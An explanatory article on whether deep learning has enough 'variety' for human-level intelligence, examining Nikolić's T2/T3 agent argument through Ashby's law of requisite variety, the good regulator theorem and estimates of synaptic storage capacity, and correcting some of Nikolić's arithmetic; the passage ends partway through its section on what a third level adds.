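# Whether current deep learning methods are varied enough to reach human-level intelligence

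## The claim and the ideas it needs

Deep learning is the family of methods behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems, from chatbots to speech recognition. A deep learning system learns from examples by making many small adjustments to a large mathematical network. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such systems could match the full range of human intellectual abilities. Danko Nikolić, a neuroscientist who joined the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in 1999, argues that a deep learning system of any practical size cannot produce enough different informed responses to cope with ordinary human life.

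Nikolić (2015), in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, estimated how many responses a memory the size of the brain's can support and how many situations an adult has to tell apart, and found the memory far too small. Nikolić (2017), in *Why Deep Neural Nets Cannot Ever Match Biological Intelligence*, repeated the case in a peer-reviewed journal and concluded that deep networks "will not suffice with fixed network architectures", where an architecture is the set of units in a network and how they connect. The remedy proposed in the abstract is to add mechanisms that rapidly alter the architecture. The conclusion is therefore narrower than the article's title, since it doesn't cover a network whose connections change within moments to suit its input, even if its builders still call it deep learning.

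### Networks, training and policies

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on an output. A "deep" network has many layers. The idea goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts' mathematical model of the neuron, which was the basis for many of the networks in today's most powerful systems, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). The units are still much cruder than biological neurons. David Beniaguev's team at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found that reproducing the behavior of one biological neuron takes a powerful deep network, according to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*.

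A training algorithm sets the network's weights. It feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many times. (Engineers also speak of parameters, meaning all the numbers that training sets; most of them are weights.) After training, the weights usually stay fixed while the network processes new inputs. For example, a network that sorts photographs of animals will label a new picture of a badger without changing its weights.

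A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text from what came before, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Large language models have billions of parameters or more. They match or exceed people on certain language tasks, and their use has spread to audio, images and video (*Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, 2025). Most are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, the same year as Nikolić's article. For each piece of text, a transformer calculates how strongly to draw on the other pieces in its input. It recalculates these strengths for each new input, using the same weights.

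Nikolić takes his terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to earn more. The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A robot vacuum cleaner might start with the policy of turning left whenever it bumps into something, and a learning algorithm might change that to turning right after enough wasted trips. Nikolić treats the learning algorithm as a policy too, but one that acts on another policy instead of the room. The two policies need different feedback, since the vacuum cleaner's steering depends on the bump and its learning depends on the reward.

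By this count, a reinforcement learning system has two levels of adaptation, so Nikolić calls it a T2-agent. The T stands for "traverse", his word for a level of adaptation. In his scheme, an individual animal is a T3-agent. Its three levels are the slow learning mechanisms that ultimately come from the genes, the fast rules by which neurons adapt, and the neural network that produces behavior. A whole species has a fourth level, evolution, which changes the genes.

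### States and bits

The dispute is about variety, the number of different states a system can take on while it interacts with its environment. *Practopoiesis* (Nikolić, 2015), the longer theoretical paper behind the calculation, relates a system's knowledge to its variety. One can give variety as a plain count or as a logarithm, and the two numbers look very different.

A bit is a single two-way choice, such as whether a light switch is on or off. Ten switches hold 10 bits and have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible states. An eleventh switch adds one bit but doubles the number of states to 2,048. In general, *n* bits allow 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, and distinguishing *N* states takes log<sub>2</sub>*N* bits.

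The number of states grows much faster than the number of bits. A trillion states take only about 40 bits. A thousand switches, which is less memory than a short email needs, have about 10<sup>301</sup> possible settings, while the visible universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Readers therefore can't compare a number of bits with a number of states until one is converted into the other. The 2015 preprint gives the brain's capacity in both units, so the conversion matters a lot.

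### The argument in five premises

Nikolić spreads the reasoning over several pages of biology and arithmetic. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. An agent that copes with its world needs at least as much variety in its informed responses as the world has in the situations it must deal with. Nikolić takes this from the law of requisite variety, a theorem by the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby.
2. The daily life of an adult demands a certain amount of variety, and the amount is very large. Nikolić estimates it from the sentences people can understand and the visual scenes they can take in.
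3. A system that only learns and acts supplies far less than this at any practical size.
4. A third level of adaptation, which reorganizes the network within about a second to suit the present situation, closes the gap.
5. Deep learning has only the two levels.

By "informed" responses, the first premise means those that reflect something the agent has learned about its surroundings. This excludes random behavior, which a machine could vary endlessly. Nikolić then reasons that an agent cannot have more informed responses than its memory has room to store. He describes memory as a set of templates, stored patterns against which the agent matches each input. The third premise depends on this description. If a network can work out a suitable response without having stored a template for it, the number of templates it can store does not set the limit on its informed responses.

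The calculation also starts with the brain and then extends to computers. Danko Nikolić estimates what the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) could store and finds that a two-level brain could not tell most five-word sentences apart. People do this easily, so he infers that the brain must have another source of variety. A machine of similar size without that source would then fail as the two-level brain does. A much bigger machine might not, so the claim always includes a condition about reasonable resources. In a message to a mailing list on artificial general intelligence, Nikolić (2016) wrote that the computer would have to be the size of Manhattan in the best case, and more likely the size of the Moon.

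Within that condition, the claim is very strong. Nikolić assumes that the two-level system stores its knowledge as efficiently as theory permits, so no better algorithm or circuit design could bring it to human level. Most critics of deep learning say that present systems lack something but leave open whether further work within the same approach could supply it, which Nikolić rules out. His claim is also easier to refute than vaguer criticisms, because a single two-level system of ordinary size with human-level abilities would show that one of his premises is false.

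The premises can fail separately. If the arithmetic is sound but language models turn out to have a third level of adaptation, perhaps in the way a transformer adjusts itself to each input, Nikolić's claim about two-level systems would hold but would not apply to language models. If the limit on two-level systems is real but fast reorganization does not overcome it, the case against deep learning would stand but the proposed remedy would fail.

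Nikolić has kept to the same diagnosis since. In an undated interview, *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*, he describes current AI as having two levels, networks and the algorithms that train them, and proposes adding "stateful gates" between them that rewire the network temporarily, for about a second. He expects such systems to learn from very small datasets, use little energy and keep learning throughout their lives. He reports no test results in the interview, and he has a commercial stake in the remedy, though neither affects whether the arithmetic is right. He founded two companies, Robots Go Mental and Gating AI, and *AI-Kindergarten*, the website of an earlier project, listed a training method as patent pending.

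In the 2016 message, Nikolić said that critics must either debunk the assumptions behind the calculation or accept that the AI of the day could not produce general intelligence. His correspondent, Jim Bromer, had already objected to a related idea, that a thinking machine must be coupled to the physical world through sensors and motors. Bromer thought the real difficulty was complexity. As a program gains knowledge, the ways of combining it multiply, and the program must either handle them all or merge them and lose some detail. This is close to Nikolić's own worry, but Bromer was not answering the 2015 calculation, which Nikolić raised only in his reply.

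Published replies that name Nikolić are hard to find. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of published arguments compiled by the research group AI Impacts, does not include his. Most of the work relevant to his argument addresses one of its premises, usually for other purposes and without mentioning him.

### Three things "varied enough" can mean

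People who say that deep learning lacks variety may mean that it has too few responses, too few levels of adaptation, or too few kinds of mechanism. The number of responses is how many situations a system can tell apart and answer suitably. Levels of adaptation include learning, fast reconfiguration and acting. Kinds of mechanism are the distinct ways a system processes information, whether its designers built them in or they formed during training.

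These vary independently. A phrase book with a million entries has many responses, but it has only one mechanism (find the phrase and read off the translation) and never learns anything. A thermostat that turns the heating on and off, adjusts its own settings every week, and over the years adjusts the size of those weekly corrections has three levels of adaptation but only two responses.

Nikolić measures a shortage of responses and attributes it to a missing level. He reasons that a level that reshapes the one above it multiplies what the two can do together. His argument depends little on how many kinds of mechanism an agent has. A T3-agent could use the same kind of rule throughout, and he would still class a T2-agent with hundreds of different algorithms as a T2-agent.

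The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the complaint about mechanisms in an interview quoted in *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may help* (2020). He says that "biological systems rely on hundreds of algorithms, not just one algorithm", and expects AI to need hundreds more before it makes comparable progress. In several related arguments on the AI Impacts list, proponents name capacities that they think current methods cannot supply, including causal models of the world, abstract rules, common sense, and compositionality (the ability to build the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts). But a missing capacity need not imply a missing mechanism, because one general mechanism might produce several capacities. AI Impacts also notes that a skeptic of these arguments can deny either that a given capacity is necessary or that current methods cannot produce it.

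Supporters of the scaling hypothesis reject the demand for many mechanisms. The essay *Scaling Hypothesis* describes the hypothesis as the theory that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences at a large enough scale. Variety still matters on this view, but it comes from the training material, so the designers do not have to provide it. Nikolić calls the prevailing reliance on ever more data and computing power the ["Brute Force Zeitgeist"]. In *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research* he grants that it works to some degree but objects that its costs grow astronomically.

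### What counts as human-level

Any claim that AI cannot reach human-level intelligence needs a definition of that level. AI Impacts uses one from a 2016 survey of AI experts: the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The group uses "current methods" to mean techniques that engineers already know, with no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works.

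This is a demanding standard. A machine that outperformed every mathematician but could not clean a hotel room would fall short of it, and so would one that did every job well but cost ten times a human's wage. The cost condition is relevant here because Nikolić's claim is also about what a system can do with reasonable resources. But he sets a lower standard, the everyday competence of an average adult who drives, follows a film, understands speech and decides what to buy. An AI system could therefore miss the AI Impacts standard for reasons unrelated to Nikolić's, such as clumsy hands or a high price, and that failure would not support his argument.

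Both yardsticks measure performance, and neither requires a machine to be conscious. AI Impacts deliberately left out arguments that a machine might lack some inner feature even while performing at a human level. It cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that machines with apparently intelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious. On the mailing list, Nikolić did present his approach as one that should satisfy both AI engineers and John Searle, the philosopher known for denying that computation alone can amount to understanding. But the variety argument is a count of distinguishable situations and suitable responses, so a two-level machine of ordinary size that handled every situation an adult can handle would refute it, whether or not the machine had any experience.

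## Ashby's law and what it proves

The first premise of Nikolić's argument comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby used a simple game to prove the law of requisite variety. The proof takes only a few lines, but it depends on a condition that people who quote the law often leave out.

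Ashby wanted to know how living things stay alive. An animal has to keep some quantities, such as its temperature and blood volume, within narrow limits despite disturbances from its surroundings. Whatever counters these disturbances is a regulator, and Ashby judged a regulator by how little of the disturbance gets through. For example, a good air conditioner keeps a room's temperature so steady that people inside with the blinds drawn can't tell whether it is hot outside.

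Ashby held that one can redescribe goals in general as keeping some quantity constant, so his law of regulation can apply to skilled action as well as to body temperature. A driver on a winding lane, for example, constantly turns the wheel to keep the car's distance from the edge steady.

### The table game

In the game, one player stands for the disturbances and the other for the regulator. The disturber picks a row of a table. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome.

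Suppose gusts of wind push a small boat between 1 and 6 meters to the right of its course. The sailor can see how strong each gust is, but can steer back by only 0, 1 or 2 meters. The table below gives the boat's final distance from its course. The bold cells show one way for the sailor to keep the number of different outcomes as low as possible.

| Push from the gust | Steer back 0 m | Steer back 1 m | Steer back 2 m |
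|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| 2 m | 2 | **1** | 0 |
| 3 m | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| 4 m | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| 5 m | 5 | **4** | 3 |
| 6 m | 6 | 5 | **4** |

The boat always ends up either 1 meter or 4 meters off course, so the sailor has cut six possible outcomes to two. No other choice of cells would cut them to one. Each column contains six different numbers, so an outcome can appear at most once in each of the three columns. The sailor can therefore get the same outcome for at most three gusts, so there must be at least two outcomes for the six gusts.

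The same reasoning works for any table in which no outcome repeats within a column, which means that a regulator that always gave the same response would get a different outcome from every disturbance. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, there must be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. To hold the outcome to a single value, the regulator therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

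The law sets a minimum number of outcomes, which a regulator may be unable to reach. One of Ashby's tables has nine disturbances and three responses, so the minimum is three outcomes, but even the best choice of responses leaves five. This is partly because one row has the same outcome in every column, and that outcome appears nowhere else. The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, not which ones are wanted. If the sailor has to stay within 2 meters of the course, no available response to a 6-meter gust is enough, even though the law alone would permit success.

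Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment. It describes how things can be arranged in a rectangular table, so no new circuit or material could overturn it. Ryan (2008) likewise points out in *What is a Systems Approach?* that it is a mathematical theorem, not a physical law. Someone who doubts a conclusion drawn from it should therefore ask whether the real situation fits the table.

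### Bits, probabilities and channels

Measured in bits, division becomes subtraction. If *V*<sub>D</sub>, *V*<sub>R</sub> and *V*<sub>O</sub> are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

*V*<sub>O</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>.

In the boat example, the six gusts have 2.58 bits of variety and the three responses have 1.58 bits, so at least 1 bit, or two outcomes, remains. Ryan prints the inequality backwards, which would turn a limit on regulators into a guarantee that they succeed.

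A plain count gives the same weight to a gust that comes every minute and one that comes once a year. Ashby gave a second version that uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which depends on how likely each state is. When all six gusts are equally likely, their entropy is 2.58 bits, the same as before. If one of them makes up 95% of all gusts and the other five 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.4 bits.

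In the proof below, H(D), H(R) and H(E) are the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome, and H(R | D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known.

1. The column condition becomes H(E | R) ≥ H(D | R). For any fixed response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.
2. One can add up the joint uncertainty of disturbance and response in either order, so H(D) + H(R | D) = H(R) + H(D | R).
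3. By the first step, the right-hand side is at most H(R) + H(E | R), which is the joint uncertainty of response and outcome.
4. That joint uncertainty is never more than H(R) + H(E).
5. It follows that H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R | D)].

The expression in square brackets is the amount of information the response carries about the disturbance. A sailor who steers at random produces varied responses, but they carry no information about the gusts, so the expression is zero and the minimum does not fall. This is why Nikolić counts only informed responses.

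The entropy version connects the law to communication. A regulator must receive information about the disturbance and pass it on in its response, so it can regulate no more than it can transmit. Shannon had already proved a similar result, his tenth theorem, that a correction channel can remove only as much noise from a message as it has capacity to carry. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), Ashby recalled that the law came first and its connection to Shannon's work became clear later.

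An exercise in Ashby's book gives a numerical example of such a limit. A general faces an army of ten divisions, each of which can maneuver with a variety of a million bits a day. The general receives information through ten signalers, who each send 60 letters a minute for 8 hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's variety can reach 10 million. If the enemy uses all that variety, no general, however clever, can achieve complete regulation.

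### Buffering, and why the popular version fails

A controller doesn't always need as many states as the thing it controls, although people often shorten the law to the claim that it does. Suppose we add a heavy keel to the boat, so that the two weakest gusts both push it 1 meter off course, the next two push it 2 meters and the two strongest push it 3. The sailor can then finish exactly 1 meter off course every time by steering back 0, 1 or 2 meters, so three responses fully control six disturbances.

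The keel breaks the condition in the proof, because outcomes now repeat within a column. Ashby covered this case too. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r* divided by *k* times *c*, which here is 6/(2 × 3), or 1. In bits, the law becomes

*V*<sub>O</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub> − *K*,

where *K* is the logarithm of *k*. Later writers call *K* buffering. It stands for everything that absorbs disturbances without a specific response. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell deals with bites and blows of every kind, with a fencer who wears no armor and has to see each thrust coming and parry it. The fencer needs a great deal of variety in responses, and the tortoise needs very little.

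In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica Web, F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn reject the popular version of the law because it leaves out *K*. Their example is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons. It can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet these two actions are usually enough to bring it somewhere favorable, even though its surroundings contain many kinds of danger and opportunity.

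The bacterium is a counterexample to the popular version of Ashby's law, but not to his theorem. Moving away works equally well against many different poisons, so in the table that response has the same outcome for all of them. The bacterium also acts repeatedly. A hundred successive choices between two actions allow 2<sup>100</sup> sequences, so its variety depends on whether one counts single actions or whole sequences.

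How one counts the disturbances matters just as much. Ryan counts disturbances that the same response can counter as one, and notes that the law depends heavily on this way of counting. The popular version ignores it and compares the number of states a controller has with the number in the system it controls. A thermostat that can only turn the heating on or off keeps a house warm, even though the air inside has an astronomical number of possible molecular arrangements, because almost all the differences between those arrangements require no change in response.

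### Constraint

Before proving the law, Ashby spent a chapter on measuring variety, and warned that the result depends on the observer. A signaler with two flags, each in one of eight positions, can make 64 combinations. An observer too far away to tell which flag is which sees only 36.

The chapter's other main idea is constraint, which exists whenever less variety occurs than could occur. Three lamps that are each on or off have eight combinations, but British traffic lights use only four of them. Likewise, a chair's four legs can move independently when loose, but once a carpenter joins them, the positions of three determine the position of the fourth.

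Ashby thought that constraint makes learning possible. In one of Pavlov's experiments, a dog could receive warmth, touch and food in eight combinations. Pavlov used only the four in which food came with every touch and never without one, whether or not there was warmth.

Had Pavlov used all eight combinations equally, there would have been nothing for the dog to learn. Ashby concluded that an organism can adapt only as far as its world is constrained. (Constraint is also part of the explanation of how neural networks handle inputs they have never met.)

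Constraints on a disturbance can make it manageable for a regulator that seems to have far too little variety. Ashby warned that when a disturbance has many parts, the first estimate of its variety tends to be too high because it treats the parts as independent. If the general's ten enemy divisions always move as one, their variety falls from 10 million bits a day to 1 million, and the shortfall shrinks from about seventeenfold to less than twofold. An estimate of the variety in human life, such as the one Nikolić needs, could be too high for the same reason.

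### Memory, levels and mechanisms

The law compares a regulator's responses with the disturbances it faces, but doesn't specify how much the regulator must remember. In Ashby's example of a heated water bath, each minute a draft may cool the bath, sunshine may warm it, or someone may put a cold object in it. Over 400 such events there are 3<sup>400</sup> possible sequences, or about 10<sup>191</sup>, and full regulation needs at least as many sequences of responses. Yet a machine that remembers only three rules, one for each kind of event, can produce all of them.

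The machine obeys Ashby's law. At every step it has three responses for three disturbances, so over 400 steps it has as many possible sequences of responses as there are possible sequences of disturbances. It could not exist if it had to store a separate answer for every sequence. It can reuse the same three responses only because the disturbances repeat and the right response to a draft, for example, does not change from day to day.

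Ashby also showed how a small regulator can bring about a larger one, which he called amplification. Suppose someone has to correct a water bath's temperature 100 times a day for a year, choosing each time between heating and cooling. That is 36,500 one-bit choices. If designing a thermostat to make these choices takes 1,000 bits of selection, the designer gets out about 36 times as much selection as they put in.

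Under the law, a regulator cannot exceed its own capacity, so any extra regulation has to come from somewhere else. Ashby imagined twenty people who must keep 2,000 rooms at a steady temperature and humidity. They could never adjust every room by hand, but they might be able to maintain 2,000 air conditioners. The air conditioners' designers have already made many of the necessary choices, and each machine measures the air in its own room, so a mechanic doesn't have to pass that information along.

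Ashby thought that mammals work this way. Their genes have limited capacity, so they build some basic regulators in the brain, which from birth use information from the surroundings to develop a much larger regulator. Training a neural network is amplification in the same sense, since engineers write a fairly short learning algorithm and the training examples supply most of the rest.

This comes close to Nikolić's idea that adding a level multiplies what an agent can do. Ashby saw no reason to stop at two levels, and suggested that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy would be a third. But he did not derive how many levels an intelligent agent must have, and in his account an extra level helps only if it has a source of information.

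The law also doesn't favor any kind of mechanism. Ashby noted that a regulator with a fixed capacity faces the same limit however one rearranges its parts. That supports Nikolić's view that a cleverer algorithm could not make up for a real shortage of responses. Equally, a regulator with one mechanism and a hundred suitable responses can satisfy the law where one with a hundred mechanisms and two responses fails.

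At the end of the book, Ashby extended his argument from regulation to intelligence, but only as speculation. He suggested that solving a problem largely means picking the right item from a set, as when a child has to find the one correct word for an object. Intelligence might then be "power of appropriate selection", and people could amplify it as they amplify physical power. The suggestion is plausible for many tests of intelligence, but it is not part of the theorem.

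### The good regulator theorem

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later published a result about a regulator's internal structure. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) states that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two match part for part. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* calls this a stronger version of the law of requisite variety. People sometimes cite the result as proof that an intelligent agent needs an internal model of the world.

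The theorem proves something more modest. It assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, and it defines success as making the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a certain state and sometimes another. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by always giving the one that leads to the more common outcome, so it is not fully successful. If both lead to the same outcome, alternating between them is needlessly complicated. The simplest of the most successful regulators therefore always gives the same response to the same state.

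*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) therefore states the conclusion as a homomorphism, a mapping that can give several states the same response. The sailor's rule is such a mapping. It pairs pushes of 1 and 4 meters with steering back 0, pushes of 2 and 5 with steering back 1, and pushes of 3 and 6 with steering back 2. By the theorem's standard, this list is a model of the wind, although it doesn't include where wind comes from or when the next gust will arrive.

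The gap between the paper's title and its proof has annoyed many readers. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, called the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. A comment on the same post quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the paper's nonstandard notation and unclear hypotheses and worked out his own version. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that the paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it proves the statement in its title. Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the definition of a model is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one, so the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models.

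Wentworth also repaired the result. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the regulator must act on partial evidence about the system. The simplest of the best regulators then bases its action only on the probabilities that the evidence supports for the system's state. In a further version, the regulator must choose what to store from its observations before it learns which task it will face. If the possible tasks are varied enough, it must keep everything the evidence implies about the system's state. That is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, and unlike in Ashby's law, the contents of memory matter.

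Researchers in artificial life had built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model. In 2025, according to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers*, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci proved that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. This holds even if the agent can't see the whole environment. Because the beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, the result does not require any particular structure inside the agent.

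Crutchfield's commentary *Requisite Complexity* connects the 1970 paper with later work on information and chaotic systems. He stresses that the main lesson of twentieth-century mathematics and physics is how hard prediction and design are. This counts against the original theorem's assumption of perfect knowledge, which few agents could satisfy outside a table game.

### Two uses of the law in AI

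Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from the law. In *Design of the Artificial*, Dehghani (2017) uses it to explain why advanced brains are hierarchical. A wider range of behavior requires more internal variety, and so more components and connections. Past a certain threshold, though, extra connections make a large system unstable. Grouping the components into modules and levels avoids this instability. Deep networks also have many levels, and Dehghani suggests their depth may be why they succeeded in some areas where earlier networks had not.

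The law supports only the first step of this explanation. A broad, shallow network with the same responses would satisfy the law equally well, so the argument for depth depends on the claims about stability and hierarchy. Dehghani did not think depth was enough for general intelligence, and wrote that the networks of the time had "no trace of AGI".

Dehghani also repeats Ashby's calculation of how long it would take to find the one correct setting of 1,000 on/off switches. Trying whole combinations would take about 10<sup>301</sup> seconds on average. Testing the switches one by one would take about 500 seconds, and testing them all separately but at the same time would take about 1 second. The number of possible settings is the same in each case, but the search is fast only when the searcher can judge each switch on its own, so a huge variety does not by itself make a problem hard.

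*Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) uses the law to set requirements. Engineers normally divide a system into parts, specify what each part should do and assemble them. Cody and colleagues argue that this method fails for an AI system that changes its surroundings and is changed by them. They propose dividing the system into a core, which stays the same over a given period, and a periphery, which changes. In a deep network, the general procedure for passing signals between layers belongs to the core, and the weights and training data belong to the periphery.

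They then compare the system's variety with its environment's, using a formula in which the lowest possible variety of outcomes is *V*<sub>D</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>, or zero if that is negative. Ashby proved only that the variety of outcomes can't go below this difference, and only when no outcome repeats within a column. For his table with nine disturbances, the formula gives three outcomes, but the best play leaves five. For the boat with the keel, it gives two, but the actual minimum is one.

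Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025) go further in *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*. They again use the popular version of the law, that a system must have at least as much variety as its surroundings to be stable, and mention Nikolić's claim about deep learning as a recent application. They reason that if the variety of the surroundings keeps growing, the fixed core must eventually fall behind, so scaling up intelligence has to depend mainly on the periphery. They illustrate the division with DNA, which changes over generations, and the nervous system, which reorganizes itself within a lifetime.

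The water bath is a counterexample to the general form of this reasoning. The number of possible sequences of drafts, sunshine and cold objects grows without limit over the weeks, yet the same three fixed rules handle them all. A fixed core becomes inadequate only if its surroundings keep producing situations that need new responses. Human life may well keep producing them, but showing this requires studying the situations people face, because the law takes the number of disturbances as given.

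## Counting the brain's responses against the world's demands

Nikolić had concluded in *Practopoiesis* that intelligence needs enough levels of adaptation as well as a massive store of knowledge. The 2015 preprint quantifies this claim. The abstract of Nikolić's 2017 journal article contains no numbers, so the corrections here apply to the preprint but may not apply to the article.

### What a brain can store

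Nikolić assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. He takes each synapse to store 4.6 bits, enough for about 24 distinguishable strengths. The total is 4.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, which he equates with about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> different states. He doesn't show how he got from bits to states, but he seems to have multiplied the 10<sup>14</sup> synapses by the 24 strengths, which gives 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>. He treats the result as the maximum number of informed responses an adult brain could produce without learning anything new.

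The figure of 4.6 bits comes from an early version of *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* by Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015); the published version gives 4.7. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories. Many synapses there sit on small bulges called spines, and spines with larger heads generally have stronger synapses.

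Occasionally one neuron's output fiber makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of activity, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the standard deviation of spine head volume within a pair was typically 8.3% of the pair's average. The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, which is equivalent to about 4.7 bits of information per synapse (log<sub>2</sub>26).

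Nikolić calls his figure optimistic, but Bartol and colleagues present theirs as a minimum. They also point out that synapses transmit unreliably, so a single signal can't reveal a synapse's strength with the precision they found. They estimate that doing so requires averaging activity over several minutes. Nikolić is interested in what people recognize "in a blink of an eye", and much of the stored information may not be available that fast.

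Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed the same block of tissue and found that its 288 spine heads fell into 24 non-overlapping size classes. At the frequencies they observed, a synapse stores 4.1 bits, compared with 4.59 if every class were equally common. They argue that the 2015 method tends to overestimate the number of sizes because it spreads them evenly over the whole range, including gaps with no spines. Adding one unusually large spine from another data set would raise the old method's count from 26 to 39, but the new method's only from 24 to 25.

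The figure also varies. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) describes differences between parts of the hippocampus. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that capacity grows after long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that researchers use as a model of learning.

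Some evidence from outside the hippocampus suggests a much lower figure. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* examines one type of connection in a mouse's visual cortex. The size of these synapses is well described as the sum of an on/off part and a continuously varying part. When two synapses joined the same pair of cells, their on/off parts tended to match but their continuous parts did not. If learning controls only the on/off part, each of these synapses stores about 1 bit.

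Other considerations would raise the estimate. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts the places where a synapse could grow as well as its possible strengths. A choice among 1,000 places, for example, would add about 10 bits. But this is what an ideal observer could read off the synapses, and a working network may be able to retrieve less. The number of synapses is also uncertain. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, had to allow for published counts of neurons and synapses that vary widely.

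Nikolić's total could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. His conclusion depends far more on how he converts bits into responses than on that total.

### What daily life requires

Nikolić starts his estimate of demand with language. He credits an educated English speaker with 15,000 words: 8,250 nouns, 3,000 verbs, 3,000 adjectives and 750 adverbs. A noun, a verb and another noun can form about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> three-word sentences, well within the brain's supposed 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> states. Adding an adjective before each noun gives about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> five-word sentences (he rounds this to 2 × 10<sup>18</sup>), about 770 times the number of states. He infers that a two-level brain could not tell most pairs of five-word sentences apart.

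He describes this gap as almost four orders of magnitude, a figure he gets by comparing the number of sentences with the number of bits. If he compared the number of sentences with his own figure for states, the gap would be less than three orders of magnitude.

Nikolić concedes that most of the sentences are nonsense and quotes random examples such as "Our insult prices the flame." If only one in a thousand made sense, the sensible ones would fit within his limit. He answers that there are many more meaningful sentences of six, seven or more words, and then makes a separate estimate based on vision.

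People can keep about four familiar objects in visual working memory, the short-term store for things they have just seen. Nikolić assumes that an adult knows 10,000 categories of object, so four objects allow (10<sup>4</sup>)<sup>4</sup>, or 10<sup>16</sup>, combinations, about four times the limit. If the capacity is three objects, there are only 10<sup>12</sup> combinations, which is well below the limit. He accepts that a two-level brain might barely be able to handle the meanings of things.

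He thinks appearance is the real difficulty, since a car can be any of several colors and face in any direction. He assumes 10,000 recognizable appearances per object and arrives at 10<sup>48</sup> combinations for three objects and 10<sup>64</sup> for four. Both numbers are too high, because 10,000 categories with 10,000 appearances each make 10<sup>8</sup> possibilities per object, so three objects allow 10<sup>24</sup> combinations and four allow 10<sup>32</sup>. To reach 10<sup>48</sup>, each object would need a trillion appearances. The corrected numbers are still far above 10<sup>15</sup>, so this mistake alone does not undermine the argument against the two-level brain.

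These estimates also treat a whole sentence or scene as a single input that the brain must match all at once. But a listener hears a sentence one word at a time, and can notice that two sentences differ as soon as one word does. That takes only enough variety to tell words apart, plus some memory of what came before. Nikolić gives a similar example, in which people can't see at a glance that two random strings of 14 letters differ in one letter and have to search for the difference. He doesn't consider whether people might also compare sentences in steps.

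### What a third level adds

To calculate what fast reorganization adds, Nikolić starts with the level that stores general concepts, which he calls the "ideatheca". He gives it 10<sup>12</sup> states, the number he found for the meanings of three objects. He gives 10<sup>10</sup> states to the part of the network that this level can quickly reshape. Since each state of one level might occur with each state of the other, he multiplies the two numbers to get 10<sup>22</sup>. He considers this enough for an adult's semantic knowledge, with plenty of room left for sensory detail.

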